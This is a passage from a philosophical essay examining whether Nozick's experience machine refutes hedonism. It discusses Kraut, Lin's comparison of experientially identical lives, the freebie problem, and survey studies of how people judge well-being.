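The arguments so far overlook some mental state theories. Bramble assumed that if only experience matters, only pleasure and pain do. Kraut disagrees in *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), arguing that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, of which pleasure is only one. If someone gave you all the pleasure of hearing an orchestra but none of the sound, you would be badly disappointed. Willem van der Deijl likewise argues in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2018) that the most plausible mental state theory counts aspects of experience besides pleasure.

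Kraut uses this view to explain some of what seems wrong with the machine. He imagines a three-year-old who asks it for two years of eating chocolate cake, comes out at five, and asks for the same again. She is making a terrible mistake because the experience is so narrow, and endless real cake that never made her ill would be just as bad. He also imagines a man who hears Bach's sonatas for solo violin in the machine, played perfectly in a hall that doesn't exist. Kraut thinks this man loses nothing by being wrong about where the music comes from. Someone who spends her life absorbed in novels is also attending to people who don't exist and whom she can't affect, and Kraut considers it philistine to say that such a life has little value for her.

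These examples may be too favorable to Kraut's view, since few people eat cake or listen to Bach to be in touch with something beyond the taste or the sound. Making a friend, one of Nozick's own examples, is different. Kraut says that what makes a life go well is the feeling of loving and being loved, and in the lecture he expressly sets aside false friends who betray us behind our backs. As a fallback, he suggests that even if some goods lie outside experience, enough good experience may be better than any amount of them. If so, it would make little practical difference that mental state theories are false.

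*Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* (Theunissen 2023) criticises the fuller version of the theory in Kraut's book *The Quality of Life* (2018). In the book, Nozick's complaint is that people in the machine don't do anything, and Kraut replies that having a thought is no different from having the experience of having it. So if the machine gives a woman the full experience of following a fugue, she must really be following it, and she is therefore active in the tank.

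Theunissen replies that understanding a piece of music differs from seeming to understand it. A listener may feel that she grasps how the parts fit together and be wrong. Kraut might say that the two experiences feel the same and are equally good for her, as he says of a mathematician whose proof may or may not be valid. But then doing something differs from having the experience of doing it, and he loses his answer to Nozick. He might instead say that real understanding feels different. In that case nobody can choose it on the machine in advance, because an active listener can always fail to understand.

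Theunissen also discusses two novelists who compose the same great novel, one in the world and one in the tank. Kraut holds that their lives go equally well, and that it makes no difference to the real novelist whether anyone reads her book. Theunissen argues that the point of writing it was to give readers something, so its success matters to how her life is going even if she never hears of it. Her pleasure at the news would be "the flower but not the fruit". This is persuasive about what novelists aim at, but a follower of Kagan can accept Theunissen's claim about how the novelist's *life* is going and still deny that readers she never hears about benefit *her*.

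Theunissen has a stronger objection to another of Kraut's arguments. Kraut describes a mathematician who solves a problem in her sleep and remembers nothing when she wakes. He thinks this does her no good, and infers that the value of solving problems lies in the experience of exploring them. Theunissen grants that activities may benefit us only when we are conscious of them, but points out that it doesn't follow that the consciousness itself is what benefits us.

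### Doing well and going well

Kagan distinguishes how well a person is doing from how well her life is going, and counts only the first as her well-being. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018), Chad Stevenson draws on this distinction but proposes that doing well and going well are both dimensions of well-being. On his view, people answering Nozick's question are weighing gains in one dimension against losses in the other, so their answers don't directly reveal what they think is good for people.

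Suppose a woman outside the machine scores 6 for how she is doing and 6 for how her life is going, and inside she would score 10 and 1. If she gives the two equal weight, she should stay out, by 12 to 11. If she counts how she is doing twice as heavily, she should plug in, by 21 to 18. Two people could therefore agree about everything that makes a life good for someone and still give opposite answers. Many would also naturally find the choice close. Stevenson finds it disconcerting that the published surveys he discusses offered only the machine or reality, with no "I don't know" option.

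What counts as doing well is less settled. The article's notes connect it with a person's subjective experience, which the machine would improve. His master's thesis, *Playing the Hand You’re Dealt* (2018), instead defines doing well as responding to one's circumstances and actively making the best of them, whatever they are. How a person is going depends on which states of affairs obtain, whether or not she brought them about. By this standard, a miserable refugee who copes bravely is doing well, and a blissful woman in the tank may not be, because she can't make the best of her circumstances if she has no idea what they are. So on the article's account, she might do better but go worse in the machine, while on the thesis's account she might do worse and go worse.

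Even if Stevenson's proposal explained every survey, it would not help hedonists, because if how a life is going is part of well-being, hedonism is false. A person who plugs in has then decided that the pleasure is worth the loss. A hedonist will answer that people are weighing their own good against something else they care about, as Kawall's soldier does on the grenade. Both explanations predict the same divided answers and the same hesitation. To choose between them, we would have to know whether the businessman's wife only wronged him or also left him worse off, and Stevenson assumes an answer.

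"Well-being" may have no single meaning precise enough to decide the point. Scanlon argued in a Tanner Lecture that no one notion of well-being plays all the roles philosophers give it, and that we have only a rough intuitive idea of it. If he is right, Kagan and Stevenson may be making the same rough idea precise in different ways. A mother who hopes that her son's wife really loves him would have no reason to hope for it any less if Kagan persuaded her that it would benefit only her son's life and not her son himself.

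## Can the case be rewritten to ask only about well-being?

Philosophers have rewritten the case to remove many of the irrelevant reasons for refusing, but no version guarantees that readers are judging only well-being. The mildest change is to have the reader choose for somebody else. A more thorough change, which Roger Crisp proposed in 2006 and Lin developed, is to drop the choice and have the reader compare two finished lives that feel the same. That comparison is the better test, although it has also drawn objections.

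### Choosing for a child

Many of the reasons you might have for refusing the machine are particular to you, such as your debts, your unfinished work and your curiosity about what becomes of your friends. Most of these reasons no longer apply if you choose for another person. Nozick relied on this when he remarked that few of us would wish a happily deceived life on our own children. Kieran Setiya, quoting his book *Life is Hard*, likewise writes that you wouldn't wish the machine on someone you love, who would be "imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped".

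Setiya's words "imprisoned" and "duped" suggest that somebody has wronged the person in the vat, whereas Nozick's customers enter freely and know what they are buying. A father horrified at the thought of strangers locking up his daughter and lying to her may be condemning the strangers. If instead a rare illness left her in a happy, lifelike dream until she died of old age, nobody would be to blame. Most fathers would presumably still not wish it on her, and neither anger at a captor nor dislike of machines could explain why.

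But he might want her company. Choosing for a stranger removes that motive, but a reader who doesn't care about the stranger may just apply a general opinion about how people ought to live.

Fred Feldman's "crib test", from *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), is a version of choosing for a child. You imagine looking into the crib of a newborn you love and hoping that her life will be a good one for her. Feldman used the test to pick out the kind of good life that theories of well-being are about, as opposed to a morally good or useful one. One of Kawall's explanations for why people refuse the machine is that they won't abandon the commitments they already have. A newborn has no commitments, so if you still wouldn't hope for a life in the machine for her, that explanation doesn't account for your reluctance.

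But parents who love a child also hope for things other than the child's well-being. A mother may hope that her son will grow up honest, even in a country where honest people go to prison. If he is later jailed for refusing to inform on a neighbour, she will be proud of what he did and sorry for him because of what happened to him. So asking whether a parent would feel sorry for a child in the machine may reveal more about well-being than asking whether the parent would put the child there. Sorrow is still an imperfect guide, since a father can be sorry that his daughter gave up the violin only because he misses the music.

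Stephen Darwall built this sort of concern into a definition of well-being in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). He proposed that something is good for a person if anyone who cares for her should want it for her, for her own sake. The definition excludes the mother's hope for an honest son to the extent that she wants it for his neighbours' sake or because honesty is right. The word "should" matters because loving parents can want the wrong things.

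Darwall also distinguished caring for someone from respecting her. Suppose a grown daughter has always said she would rather know the truth than be happy. A father who keeps her out of the machine may be respecting her values rather than promoting her welfare. The crib test avoids this complication as well, because a newborn has no values to respect.

A hedonist can accept Darwall's whole definition and add that pleasure and freedom from pain are all that anyone should want for a child for the child's own sake. Darwall therefore clarifies what readers have to judge, but they must still work out which of their hopes are for the child's own sake. Hawkins describes a similar dilemma for people choosing for themselves. If we decide beforehand which of their desires are self-interested, we have to rely on a theory of well-being, which begs the question against anyone who holds a mental state theory.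 If we don't decide, we often can't tell how to interpret a refusal. When a parent chooses for a child, we face the same dilemma about the parent's hopes.

### Comparing two lives that feel the same

Experientially identical lives feel exactly the same from the inside but differ in the facts outside the mind. In Crisp's example, one person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other has the same experiences in a machine. Hawkins's version of the example is about twins, Molly and Polly.

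Lin turned the comparison into an argument against hedonism. A and B have the same experiences throughout their lives, but B spends his life in an experience machine. In Weijers and Nicholls's (2018) summary of the case, nobody cares about B or depends on him.

1. A is higher in welfare than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in welfare than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Neither A, B nor the reader has to choose anything here. The first premise of Lin's argument is already a judgement about welfare, so the argument doesn't rely on what anyone wants and avoids Silverstein and Kawall's objection that wanting contact with reality doesn't make it good for us. Nobody switches from one life to another either, so a reader's preference for the status quo should have no effect. Theron Pummer, in *Lopsided Lives* (2017), counts this among the advantages of Crisp's version. Hawkins adds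 that people find a finished life easier to accept, because they may worry that a machine will break down in future but can readily believe that Polly's never did.

Hawkins goes a little too far in saying that desires unrelated to welfare cannot distract us when we have no choice to make. A reader who loves truth may still look down on Polly's life. Hawkins also asks which twin has the "better life", which a reader could take to mean the more admirable one. A follower of Kagan could even agree that Molly's life went better while denying that Molly was better off. Lin's word "welfare" is less open to these readings, provided readers understand it as he does.

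The argument also proves less than Nozick's readers often wanted it to. Because A and B have the same amount of pleasure, A is better off if contact with reality has any value for him, however little. Somebody who accepts the argument could still plug into Nozick's machine for the extra pleasure. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, makes the same point about the original case. A person can reject mental state theories and still think the machine's pleasures outweigh everything she would lose.

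Lin counts only the welfare that A and B accrue during their lives, which avoids the earlier dispute about whether people who read A's novel after his death can benefit him. He concludes that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out. A hedonist can therefore accept that A seems better off and still argue that the rest of the evidence favours her theory.

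### Does the real life seem better because it does more good?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think morality distorts this comparison too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in 2014 that the real life is morally superior because it contributes to the world and the machine life doesn't. When we judge that the real life is better for the person, we may be responding to that moral superiority.

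This complaint about Crisp's example is reasonable, since important scientific discoveries usually help other people. The stipulation that nobody depends on B ensures that B neglects no one, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because A may still do a great deal of good.

We can change the case so that A does no good for others. Imagine an amateur astronomer who lives alone on an island and spends forty years mapping the craters of the moon. A fire destroys her notebooks on the night she dies. Her double has the same forty years of experiences in a machine. Neither affects anyone else. If the real astronomer still seems better off, her contribution to the world can't be the reason.

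These two may well seem to differ less than Crisp's two lives do, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer could take that as confirmation. But if the case leaves no one for the astronomer to help, it also leaves no one to love her or learn from her work, and critics of hedonism think both would be good for her.

A better version keeps A's friends and discoveries but removes their net benefit to the world. Suppose that if A had never lived, her friends would have found other friends just as good, and a rival would have published her discoveries the following week. Then neither A's life nor B's makes the world better, but A still has real friends and has really discovered something. Many readers will probably still think that she is better off than B. A hedonist could answer that we still admire A for what she did, but that is a different objection from the one about contributing to the world.

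### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls object to the structure of the comparison. The real life has all the pleasure of the machine life and contact with reality as well. In their illustration, both lives score 7 out of 10 for experience, but the real life scores 9 for reality and the machine life scores 1. No reasonable person is completely certain that only experience matters, so everyone should prefer the real life, if only to be safe. They call this the freebie problem.

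They apply the same reasoning to the theory that only satisfied desires make a life go well. Suppose someone who holds this theory compares two lives that satisfy her desires equally well, one very happy and the other very unhappy. She should obviously prefer the happy one, but that doesn't mean she has given up her theory. Buscicchi compares the problem to asking whether you would rather have a house with health insurance or just the house. Choosing the insurance shows only that you think it might be worth something.

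Take a woman who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism and gives a 5 per cent chance to the view that contact with reality is also good for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pleasure in each life is worth 70 to the person living it, and that contact with reality is worth another 20 if it matters at all. She values the machine life at 70. The expected value of the real life is

(0.95 × 70) + (0.05 × 90) = 71.

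She should choose the real life, although she is nearly certain that it is no better. Geist generalizes this. If *p* is the probability that only experience matters, *x* is the value of the experiences and *y* is the value that reality would have if it mattered, then the real life is worth *x* + (1 − *p*)*y* and the machine life is worth *x*. If *y* is positive, the real life is worth more for anyone less than certain of hedonism.

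This is a serious problem for arguments based on what people would choose. A woman who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism and one who is 95 per cent sure that it is false will both choose the real life, so their choices don't help us tell them apart.

But Lin's first premise is about who is better off, not what anyone would choose. Suppose two envelopes each contain £70, and one has a 5 per cent chance of also containing a £20 note. If someone offers you either envelope, you should take that one. But if someone asks whether it contains more money, you should say that it probably doesn't. In the same way, the woman who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should choose A's life but say that A is probably no better off than B. Someone who says that A *is* better off is expressing more than a small doubt about hedonism.

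Weijers and Nicholls anticipate this reply. They say that choosing a life, preferring it and having a brute intuition that it is more valuable are effectively equivalent in most cases. Buscicchi supports them with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He suggests that fast thinking favours getting more over getting less, and that our judgement about A and B comes from this preference.

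They could be right about some readers, but they offer no evidence that small doubts usually turn into firm judgements about value. The case of the two friends on the hillside, one watching a star that still exists and the other a star that has burned out, suggests otherwise. A true belief about the star is also a freebie, and nobody can be certain that it is worthless. Yet people can easily judge that the friends had equally good evenings. If they see no difference between the friends, a judgement that A is better off than B must come from more than the possibility that truth has value.

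Small doubts also wouldn't explain a strong intuition. If a woman is 95 per cent sure of hedonism and still finds it obvious that A is better off, her judgement conflicts with her theory. She may keep the theory, but the conflict is the kind of reason against hedonism that Lin has in mind.

If a questionnaire only lets people say that one life is better than the other, someone who thinks the two are probably equally good must still pick one, and the freebie gives her a reason to pick the real life. An option for "equally good" would let her say what she thinks.

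Weijers and Nicholls would rather make people pay for reality by adding extra pleasure to the machine life. With the same invented numbers, these are the answers that three people should give:

| Chance she gives that reality matters | Expected value of the real life | Choice if the machine life is worth 70 | Choice if it is worth 75 | Choice if it is worth 85 | With equal pleasure, is the real life better for the person? |
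|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | Real | Machine | Machine | Probably not |
| 50% | 80 | Real | Real | Machine | Unsure |
| 95% | 89 | Real | Real | Real | Probably |

Offering a little extra pleasure is enough to distinguish the near-certain hedonist from the others. But these choices depend on both how likely someone thinks it is that reality matters and how much she thinks it would be worth if it does. The woman in the middle row refuses an extra 5 because she is half sure that reality is worth 20. Someone certain that it is worth 10 would make all the same choices, even though she would be certain that hedonism is false and the woman in the middle row has no settled opinion.

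The version that Weijers and Nicholls finally recommend therefore asks readers to rate two lives from 1 to 10 for how good each was for the person living it. One person spends his whole life in a machine and has very good experiences, and the other lives in the real world and has slightly good ones. Both lives are very unlike the reader's own, which should reduce any preference for what is familiar.

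This design avoids freebies, but it can miss value that Lin's comparison would detect. Someone who thinks friendship and knowledge have modest value, and pleasure has a lot, rejects hedonism but will still rate the machine life higher. Weijers and Nicholls also propose that it is reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority of acceptable responses favour the machine life. That seems too generous to critics of hedonism, since a large minority might rate the machine life lower for seeming ugly or self-indulgent.

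### Comparisons without a machine

Weijers and Nicholls think Lin's argument is nearly redundant, because Kagan's deceived businessman already gives us two lives that feel the same. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, argues that this case is no better, since the undeceived life again offers a freebie. Weijers also doubts that so much deception could go unnoticed or leave the man's experiences unchanged. We know about the affair while trying to imagine a man who doesn't, and the affairs we have come across are ones that somebody discovered. Readers may also think less of the man for being fooled.

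Weijers considered a simple repair in which the wife's affair makes her husband happier by giving him more time to himself. He rejected it because readers might still see the husband as a loser. He instead proposed a gentler story about Jenny and Fred, a married couple who love to discuss their atheism. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the discussions because Jenny enjoys them so much. His new faith teaches him to value marriage, so he becomes a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident without Jenny ever suspecting anything. In the alternative version, Fred plays an online game instead of looking into religion, deceives nobody, and has an ordinary marriage with ups and downs. The question is which Jenny has the better life for herself, leaving morality aside.

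Fred isn't callous and Jenny isn't a fool, so this story avoids much of the scorn and indignation that might affect our view of the businessman. But a preference for the deceived Jenny would give hedonism little support. Fred's extra affection is real, and a critic who thinks loving relationships are good for people will count it as a benefit to her. His secret is also much less damaging than an affair would be. A critic can say that Jenny lost something when her favourite conversations became a performance, and that the better marriage made up for it.

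The businessman still helps test the moral explanation of Lin's case. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's point about contributing to the world doesn't apply to him, because the deceived man can employ as many people and give as much to charity as his undeceived counterpart. Buscicchi's moral explanation is that our disgust at the family's behaviour affects our judgement of the man's welfare. That doesn't apply to Lin's B if the beings who run his machine are as friendly as Nozick's. So neither explanation accounts for both judgements. A hedonist can use one for each case, but she has to explain why two unrelated mistakes lead people to the same conclusion, that someone can be worse off without feeling any different.

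Crisp himself now thinks the machine is a distraction. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a more sophisticated machine that creates a virtual world shared by many people, who make real choices and form real friendships there. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and skill as climbing the real one. Once so many goods are available inside, he finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter in itself. Some readers who think Polly is missing something may be thinking of her friends, and might not mind the tank if her friends were in it with her.

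Crisp would test hedonism by comparing two people with the same overall balance of pleasure, only one of whom has a great deal of knowledge. This removes the tank, the deception and anyone who might be to blame for them. But the knowledge is still a freebie, since it comes with no loss of pleasure, and we might prefer the life that has it because knowledge is impressive, whether or not it is good for the person who has it. One reader of Crisp's post objected that no knowledge seems valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine, in which case a hedonist could concede the point and carry on much as before. Hedonism would still be false, but the mistake would matter little in practice.

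### Readers who see no difference

All these comparisons depend on readers finding one person better off than the other. Pummer finds it intuitive that the real life has the higher level of well-being, but Bramble doesn't. In *The Experience Machine*, he says dropping the choice substantially weakens Nozick's objection. He has some sense that plugging in midway through life isn't best for a person, but he finds it far more natural to think that A and B are equally well off than that the person should plug in for her own good.

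In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble finds it harder to have clear intuitions about the identical lives, because he is tempted to think that a single stream of experience would mean there was only one person. He also wonders whether a machine could copy an experience such as choosing freely. He offers another case that involves only one person, the Same-Experiences Machine, which works out everything you would have experienced if you had stayed outside and then gives you exactly those experiences. You don't remember plugging in, and may even believe that you decided against it. Bramble thinks using the machine makes no difference to your well-being, though he accepts that not everyone will agree.

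Bramble's case faces the freebie problem because you lose nothing by staying outside, so even a slight suspicion that real friends are better for you should make you stay. Real indifference would therefore be quite strong evidence that someone sees no value for herself in reality. Merely finding this machine more acceptable than Nozick's, which is the least Bramble hopes his readers will agree to, would be much weaker evidence. He thinks Nozick's machine might be unable to supply the full pleasures of love, while this one would copy them from the life you would have had. A critic of hedonism could agree that this makes it the less bad of the two.

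A hedonist might also complain that Lin's argument begs the question, because its first premise is that A is better off than B, and anyone who accepts hedonism will deny that. Lin replies that the premises of a valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is true, so any reason to doubt the conclusion is also a reason to doubt that all the premises are true. If that were enough to beg the question, every valid argument would beg the question.

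Following the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Lin asks instead whether someone could have a reason to believe the premise without already having a reason to believe the conclusion. For example, a student who has never heard of hedonism might hear about A and B and intuitively judge that A is better off. Her judgement doesn't rest on any view about hedonism, so she gains a reason to doubt the theory when she later learns that it implies otherwise.

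The same argument may not persuade Bramble, who finds it more natural to think that the two lives are equal. Lin cites James Pryor's view that an argument can justify its conclusion even when it can't persuade a particular audience. But if Bramble and the student have both understood the question and thought about it equally carefully, Bramble's judgement is evidence too, and the student should be somewhat less confident once she learns of it.

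## What do people say when asked about well-being directly?

When researchers ask which life would be best for a person, about half of respondents favour the machine if it offers much more pleasure. If the two lives are equally happy, about nine in ten favour the real one. So most people seem to think contact with reality is worth something to the person who has it, though many think enough extra pleasure is worth more. Neither figure is very secure, because few researchers have asked about well-being directly. Most have asked what people would choose, what future we should want, or who has a good life, and people can answer those questions without deciding what is good for the person concerned.

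### Boris's choice

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers gave some students Nozick's 1974 case and others a new case about a stranger called Boris. Richard Rowland reprints the new case in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017). Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones outside it. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing.

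Weijers told participants to ignore any effects on Boris's family, friends, dependants and society, and to assume that the machines always work. He then asked, "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself in this situation?" This is a question about well-being, or very nearly one, and 54.5 per cent answered that Boris should choose the machine. The 79 students who read Nozick's case were instead asked about choice, and only 16 per cent of them said that they would plug in.

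Rowland says that 82 people answered about Boris. The number in Weijers's own notes is 77, which must be right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5 per cent and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage. Forty-two out of 77 is a very slim majority. If opinion among such students were evenly divided, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least 42 out of 77 would pick the machine.

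We can't attribute the rise from 16 to 54.5 per cent to the words "for himself", because the two cases differ in many other ways. Nozick's readers choose for themselves, have never tried the machine, and would be leaving the only life they know. Weijers's readers choose for Boris, a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine and had his best times there. Weijers also tells them to imagine that they have tried a machine themselves and found it vastly more enjoyable than normal life.

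Weijers also tested versions in between. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of slides for a talk, divides a total difference of 40 percentage points into three steps. Rewriting the case to remove distractions, while still asking people about themselves, accounts for 16 points. Moving the decision to a stranger accounts for 12, and giving the stranger a past that is half real and half simulated accounts for another 12. Even the first step combines several changes. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to tell two groups the same story about Boris, then ask one group which life they would choose in his place and the other which life would be better for him.

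Small changes to the story may also matter. When Weijers ran an earlier version in 2011, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) favoured the machine for the stranger. That version said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas the later one said only that it felt as if they did. The drop from 60 to 54.5 per cent could easily be chance, but a critic of hedonism who values making one's own decisions has a reason to prefer the earlier machine.

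Weijers's answer options were less precise than his question. Participants could tick either "Boris should choose the Experience Machine life" or "Boris should choose the real life". A participant might think that the machine would be best for Boris but that he ought to face the truth about his life anyway. That participant would have to remember that "should" means "should, for his own good", and some may have forgotten.

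### When neither life is happier

Rowland objects that Weijers's result doesn't show how many people are hedonists. Someone who chooses the machine may think that reality is good for Boris but that the machine's extra pleasure is worth more to him. Rowland calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. The view seems quite commonsensical, since even people who value contact with reality might advise Hawkins's homeless orphan to plug in.

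Rowland therefore removed the extra pleasure. In the new story, Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in each place, and he will be equally happy whichever life he picks. The machine won't break down, and he must choose one of the two lives or die. Rowland used the same question and answer options as Weijers, and surveyed 81 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Seventy-three (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

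A hedonist should think that the two lives are equally good for Boris, and Rowland gave her no box to tick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this mistake so large that it severely undermines the study. Rowland has an answer, however, because participants also had to explain their choices:

- Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference which life Boris picked.
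- Most of the 73 wrote something to the effect that reality matters in itself.
- People who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and hardly anyone ticked the machine.

The freebie problem weakens the last of these points, since Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. The written explanations are much better evidence. But a person who writes that reality matters in itself may mean that truth is important regardless of who benefits, not that it makes Boris's life go better for him. Suppose that a third of the 73 meant this and would have called the lives equally good for Boris if pressed. About 49 of the 81, or 60 per cent, would still judge the real life better for him.

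The two studies' results fit together well if most people hold something like Rowland's Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. They would choose reality for Boris when he loses no pleasure by it, but disagree about whether it is worth a large loss of pleasure. The comparison is rough because Weijers asked first-year philosophy and marketing students, while Rowland asked people who do online tasks for money.

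Rowland finds the same pattern in experiments that Felipe De Brigard published in 2010. De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. If it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent did. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that only 13 per cent of De Brigard's participants chose reality, without mentioning that this figure comes from the prison version, in which three of 24 students chose reality.

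### Questions about something else

De Brigard asked people about their preferences, and most other surveys of the machine also measure preference or choice. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of participants would accept the machine, while 53 per cent would accept a pill that produces pleasant experiences. As the Internet Encyclopedia points out, the pill changes how a person feels but not what she perceives, so someone who takes it keeps her real friends and job. The difference therefore doesn't show that people care only about pleasure once the science fiction is removed.

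Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, thought that Nozick's machine was a poor test of hedonism for almost the opposite reason. It offers a whole life of varied experiences, so someone who isn't a hedonist could accept it in order to pursue truth or beauty. Inglis instead described a machine that gives only pleasure, like a permanent heroin high with no virtual world, and imagined every sentient being plugged into one. She asked people at a Chinese university, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?" Only 5.3 per cent said yes.

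This isolates pleasure better than Nozick's case does, but the question is no longer about anyone's well-being. A participant might think everyone in such a world would be as well off as possible, and still be appalled at the end of science, music and family life. She might also think we have no right to decide this for every animal on earth. Even if Inglis's participants were thinking about well-being, they may have objected only to how empty the experience is. Kraut, who thinks many kinds of experience are good for people, could reject Inglis's future without giving up his mental state theory.

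Economists usually study welfare through choices. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) planned an experiment on what happens when a person gets what he wants without knowing it, and they described the design in advance in the AEA RCT Registry (2023). A participant called Alex would like two books with genuine handwritten notes to him from their authors, the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. He could instead get the same books with forged notes that nobody can tell from the real ones. Other participants decide how much they would take from Alex's surprise cash bonus, up to $50, to get him the genuine notes. They decide twice, once assuming he will know which books he has and once assuming he won't.

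Someone who thinks that only Alex's experience matters should pay nothing for genuine notes if Alex will never know whether they are genuine. In Arrieta Zefferino's summary of the research, *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, 22 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as depending only on what he believes, 42 per cent as independent of what he believes, and 29 per cent as depending on both belief and reality.

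Unlike the people who answered about Boris, these participants were spending somebody's money, so they had a reason to take the question seriously. But the researchers have to infer what participants thought about welfare from what they chose. A woman may give up $5 of Alex's bonus out of respect for what he would want, whether or not she thinks it benefits him. Arrieta and Bolte assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves. Even if that's true, the choices may not show what people think about welfare, because people choosing for themselves also pursue things that do them no good. Kawall's scientist, for example, gives up valuable experiences for her theory.

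The registered plan also includes a question about being better off. An art collective mixes an original Andy Warhol drawing, worth $20,000, with 999 perfect copies and sells them for $250 each. Is the person who unknowingly gets the original better off than if she had got a copy? This question is closer to what philosophers want to know, but "better off" can also mean "richer", so a participant may say yes just because the buyer owns something valuable.

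### A happy man whom everyone despises

Some researchers have set aside the experience machine and studied how people use words such as "happy" and "doing well". Haybron began with informal surveys. Josh Knobe's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited* describes one about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. Participants said the man was happy but did not have well-being. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron summarised several such surveys and concluded that most people probably aren't hedonists about well-being. He also called his methods primitive and noticed that answers about well-being depended heavily on subtle differences in wording.

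Kneer and Haybron (2024) followed these up with a series of experiments in *Happiness and well-being*. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments from an earlier draft. In the first two, a man feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned of the deception. Different studies asked whether he was happy or doing well, whether he had a happy, good or enviable life, and whether he had a high degree of well-being. For every term, the ratings depended mainly on his state of mind. The deception affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy". Two further experiments combined good and bad states of mind with good and bad circumstances. Circumstances had a sizeable effect on the ratings, but states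 of mind had a much larger one.

A hedonist might welcome the finding that feelings count for most, but her theory requires that nothing else counts. It implies that if the man feels the same, his family's contempt makes no difference to how well he is doing, so even a modest drop in that rating is evidence against it. The results also count against anyone who thinks it obvious that a contented, deceived life is a wretched one for the person living it.

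These results also bear on Kagan's suggestion that an unnoticed betrayal makes a man's life go worse without making him worse off. If ordinary people thought this way, learning of the deception should have lowered their ratings of the man's life but not of how he was doing. In fact, it affected their ratings of "good life" and "doing well" in similar ways. A follower of Kagan can reply that people use "doing well" loosely, for a man's affairs as well as for the man himself.

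Asking the same people to rate the man's well-being before and after they learn that his family despises him has a drawback. When they see the question again, they may guess that the researchers expect a different answer.

### The plantation owner and the doctor

If refusals of the machine partly reflect moral disapproval, it matters whether people can keep morality out of their judgements about well-being. Some early experiments suggested that they can't. Knobe describes one by Sven Nyholm about a doctor who finds deep fulfilment in his work, either at a field hospital in Africa or at a Nazi death camp. People called the field hospital doctor happy but not the death camp doctor, though both had the same feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia likewise takes the evidence to suggest that people don't normally distinguish clearly between morality and well-being.

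Kneer and Haybron suspect that the examples explain this result, because readers may not believe that a man who does monstrous things is at peace with himself. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024), they therefore chose wrongs that people have committed with a clear conscience and their society's approval. One story is about Simon, a wealthy plantation owner in the American South in the early 1800s, whose slaves live in harsh conditions and often suffer cruel treatment. He pays little attention to this, has a close family and interesting hobbies, and sleeps well at night. Bernard is a wealthy doctor in the same region who has cured many people, and Kneer and Haybron describe his home life and state of mind in almost the same words. The other two stories involve a tribal warrior and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country.

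Each of the 283 participants read about one such pair and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each man "is a morally good person", "is happy", "is doing well" and "leads a good life". The usual measure of such differences, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. Bad character lowered the ratings as follows:

| Statement | Effect of bad character (Cohen's *d*) |
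|---|---|
| "is happy" | 0.36 |
| "is doing well" | 0.43 |
| "leads a good life" | 1.02 |
| "is a morally good person" | 2.03 |

So bad character lowered the average for "doing well" a little, but about three-quarters of participants gave both men the same score on that statement, so the remaining quarter produced the whole effect. For "good life", only about a third gave both men the same score. Participants still rated the bad men's lives near the middle of the scale, although they rated the men themselves as thoroughly bad. Kneer and Haybron infer that most people use "good life" for a life that is good in whatever ways matter, including morality and well-being.

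This is the best evidence so far that ordinary people can judge well-being without judging character, but "doing well" has more than one meaning, which weakens the evidence. A reader who says that a rich plantation owner is doing well may mean that he is prospering, as when people say a shop is doing well. Kneer and Haybron acknowledge that they assume the phrase expresses the idea of well-being.

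The finding also makes it risky to test hedonism by asking who has the "better life", as Hawkins does about Molly and Polly. Many readers may take those words in the broad sense.

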